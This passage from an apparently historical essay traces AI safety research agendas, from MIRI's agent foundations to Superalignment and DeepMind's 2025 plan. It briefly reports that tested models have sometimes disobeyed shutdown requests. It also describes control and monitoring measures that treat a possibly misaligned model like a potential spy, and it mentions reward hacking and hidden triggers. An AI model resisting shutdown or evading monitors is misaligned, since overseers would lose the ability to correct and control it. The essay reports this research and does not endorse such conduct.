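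The rival explanation is that MIRI was studying the wrong kind of system. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar objection in 2016, and it applies even more to the unpublished programme. Even if that programme had succeeded, developers would have had to replace gradient descent, which was working extremely well for them, with a method that Soares did not expect to compete on efficiency or speed of development.

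MIRI's lack of progress fits both explanations, and which one seems more likely depends on the problem. Logical induction answered a good part of the question it addressed, but AI developers have had no practical use for it, which suggests that the question was the wrong one for making today's systems safe. Soares would reply that he never meant it for practical use. Corrigibility looks more like a real problem that proved too hard. Researchers now routinely measure whether models obey requests to shut down, and nobody has met all the requirements that MIRI set out in 2015. But when models have disobeyed so far, it has looked more like a habit of finishing tasks than the strategic resistance MIRI had in mind.

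The 2017 programme is harder to judge because MIRI published so little of it. Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, suggests that secrecy was part of the problem. He thinks private research is much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though he notes that some at MIRI disagree. The work had also left him feeling somewhat burned out. There was always an idea that a good enough discovery would lead to something, but he never knew what. This is one researcher's view, written after he had lost his job, but it fits the drawbacks that Soares had predicted.

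Not everyone at MIRI regards the older, public work as a failure. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, one employee called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

Money became a problem for this research only after MIRI had dropped it. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no grant and was asking for donations on Patreon. MIRI's decision process, and then the search for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time that year.

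Demski's main subject is still the problem of tiling agents. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". But Demski was still looking for general conditions under which one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. His profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, now lists him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE (*Abram Demski*).

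Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names eight people under agent foundations. They include Demski and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. For several related lines of work it also estimates the number of full-time researchers:

| Line of work | Full-time researchers | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund; ARIA; UK AI Security Institute; Coefficient Giving |
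| Tiling agents | 1–10 | None |
| Natural abstractions, or how different minds might come to share concepts | 1–10 | None |
| Proofs that a safety method works given unlimited resources | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Improving models by training on their outputs | Over 500 | Most of the industry |

ARIA is the British government's agency for speculative research, and Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough, and a blank for funders doesn't mean there are none. But the difference between the last row and the others is too large to be explained by rough figures.

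The British government is now one of the more important supporters of theoretical work. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes learning theory among its subjects, on the grounds that it can help predict when a model that did well in training will act unsafely elsewhere. The field also has its own conference series. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, invited applications for the third meeting, planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University with about 35 people.

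### The authors of *Concrete Problems*

Amodei moved to OpenAI soon after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and Christiano and Olah later joined him there. Amodei left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He became its chief executive. Olah, another co-founder, leads its interpretability team.

Christiano also left OpenAI in early 2021. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team became METR in 2023, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The centre's theoretical work is closer to MIRI's style than anything in *Concrete Problems* is. Its researchers want formal explanations of neural networks that predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as running it on many samples would. Such explanations would be most useful for behaviour too rare to turn up in tests.

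Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stayed there until August 2024. He then went to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, but left within six months and joined a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for studying other AI systems. According to Arb Research, Schulman is one of Transluce's funders. Mané left the field and founded SourceCred, a project for crediting people's contributions to open-source software.

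No organisation ever had the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as its programme, so no programme closed when the authors dispersed. What happened to each problem depended largely on how well it suited language models. Reward hacking and scalable oversight became everyday concerns at the companies where the authors worked, while impact measures and safe exploration became less central to safety research.

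### How later lists changed

In 2021 Schulman and Steinhardt joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which replaced the five problems with four areas. Robustness means withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting when something has gone wrong, including abilities or hidden triggers that nobody knew a model had. Robustness and monitoring together cover most of what *Concrete Problems* called distributional shift. Alignment includes side effects and reward hacking. The fourth area, systemic safety, was new. It concerns the world around the model and includes, for example, using machine learning to defend computer networks or to help institutions make better decisions. Safe exploration no longer has its own heading.

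Two of these changes reflect what had happened since 2016. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted people to look for hidden abilities in models, because large language models had shown some that their developers had not planned. They also wanted to deal with attackers, whom Amodei and colleagues had mostly left to neighbouring fields.

In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers published recommendations for work by others. Scalable oversight was the only one of the five problems that still had a main heading under its old name. Much of the rest concerned how to test what a model can do and whether it is aligned, how to understand its reasoning, and how to control it. Control here means arranging a model's work so that it can't do serious damage even if it tries to. This heading would have seemed odd in 2016, when the typical example was a robot that might accidentally knock over a vase.

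In 2024, Krueger, who had co-written the 2018 reward-modeling agenda, Usman Anwar and many co-authors described 18 challenges for language models and listed more than 200 research questions. Several were social or political, such as whose values a model should follow, a question the 2018 agenda had set aside.

### Superalignment

Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in January 2021. In July 2023 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, became joint heads of a new team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan delegated more to AI than the 2018 agenda had. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use a great deal of computing power to have it do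 the alignment research.

In May 2024, after the team had existed for ten months, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. As MIRI reported at the time, Leike said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the company's some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August.

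According to Leike, the team did not get the resources and priority it needed from a company with products to sell. Lack of results is not a good explanation for the team's end, since it published its weak-to-strong experiments within its first six months and the CriticGPT paper came out a month after the team dissolved.

The research continued at Anthropic, which Leike joined the same month to work on the same problems. Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers in 2026, pursuing the goal that Superalignment had set in 2023. OpenAI had several safety teams in 2025, but Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda.

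### DeepMind's plan of 2025

In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Two of them, Legg and Everitt, had also written the 2018 paper. The two documents share the expectation that advanced AI will come from something like current machine learning, and that people will need AI help to supervise it. The newer one calls this help "amplified oversight", with debate as a leading example. But oversight is now one part of a larger plan:

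| | Reward-modeling agenda (2018) | DeepMind plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Not mentioned | Named as a clear example of severe harm |
| Misuse | Outside its scope | One of two main subjects |
| Whose intentions define misalignment | The user's | The developer's |
| Main safeguards | A good reward model, and reasons to trust the trained agent | Better training, plus security measures in case it fails |

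The change in the last row matters most. Leike and colleagues wanted to produce an aligned agent and then establish that people could trust it. Shah and colleagues also plan for the possibility that a model turns out misaligned anyway. Developers would treat it like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and having other systems monitor what it does. The plan therefore depends less on the assumption that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, but it requires monitors that a capable model can't fool.

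The change in the third row comes partly from taking misuse seriously. An agent that carried out a criminal's wishes counted as aligned under the 2018 agenda, but in the 2025 plan a model that refuses such a user is doing what its developer intended.

Shah and colleagues give much less attention to harm that an AI system causes without knowing it. Their example is a system running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They call such cases mistakes and expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and backup systems, to deal with most of them. A cleaning robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet would be in the same category.
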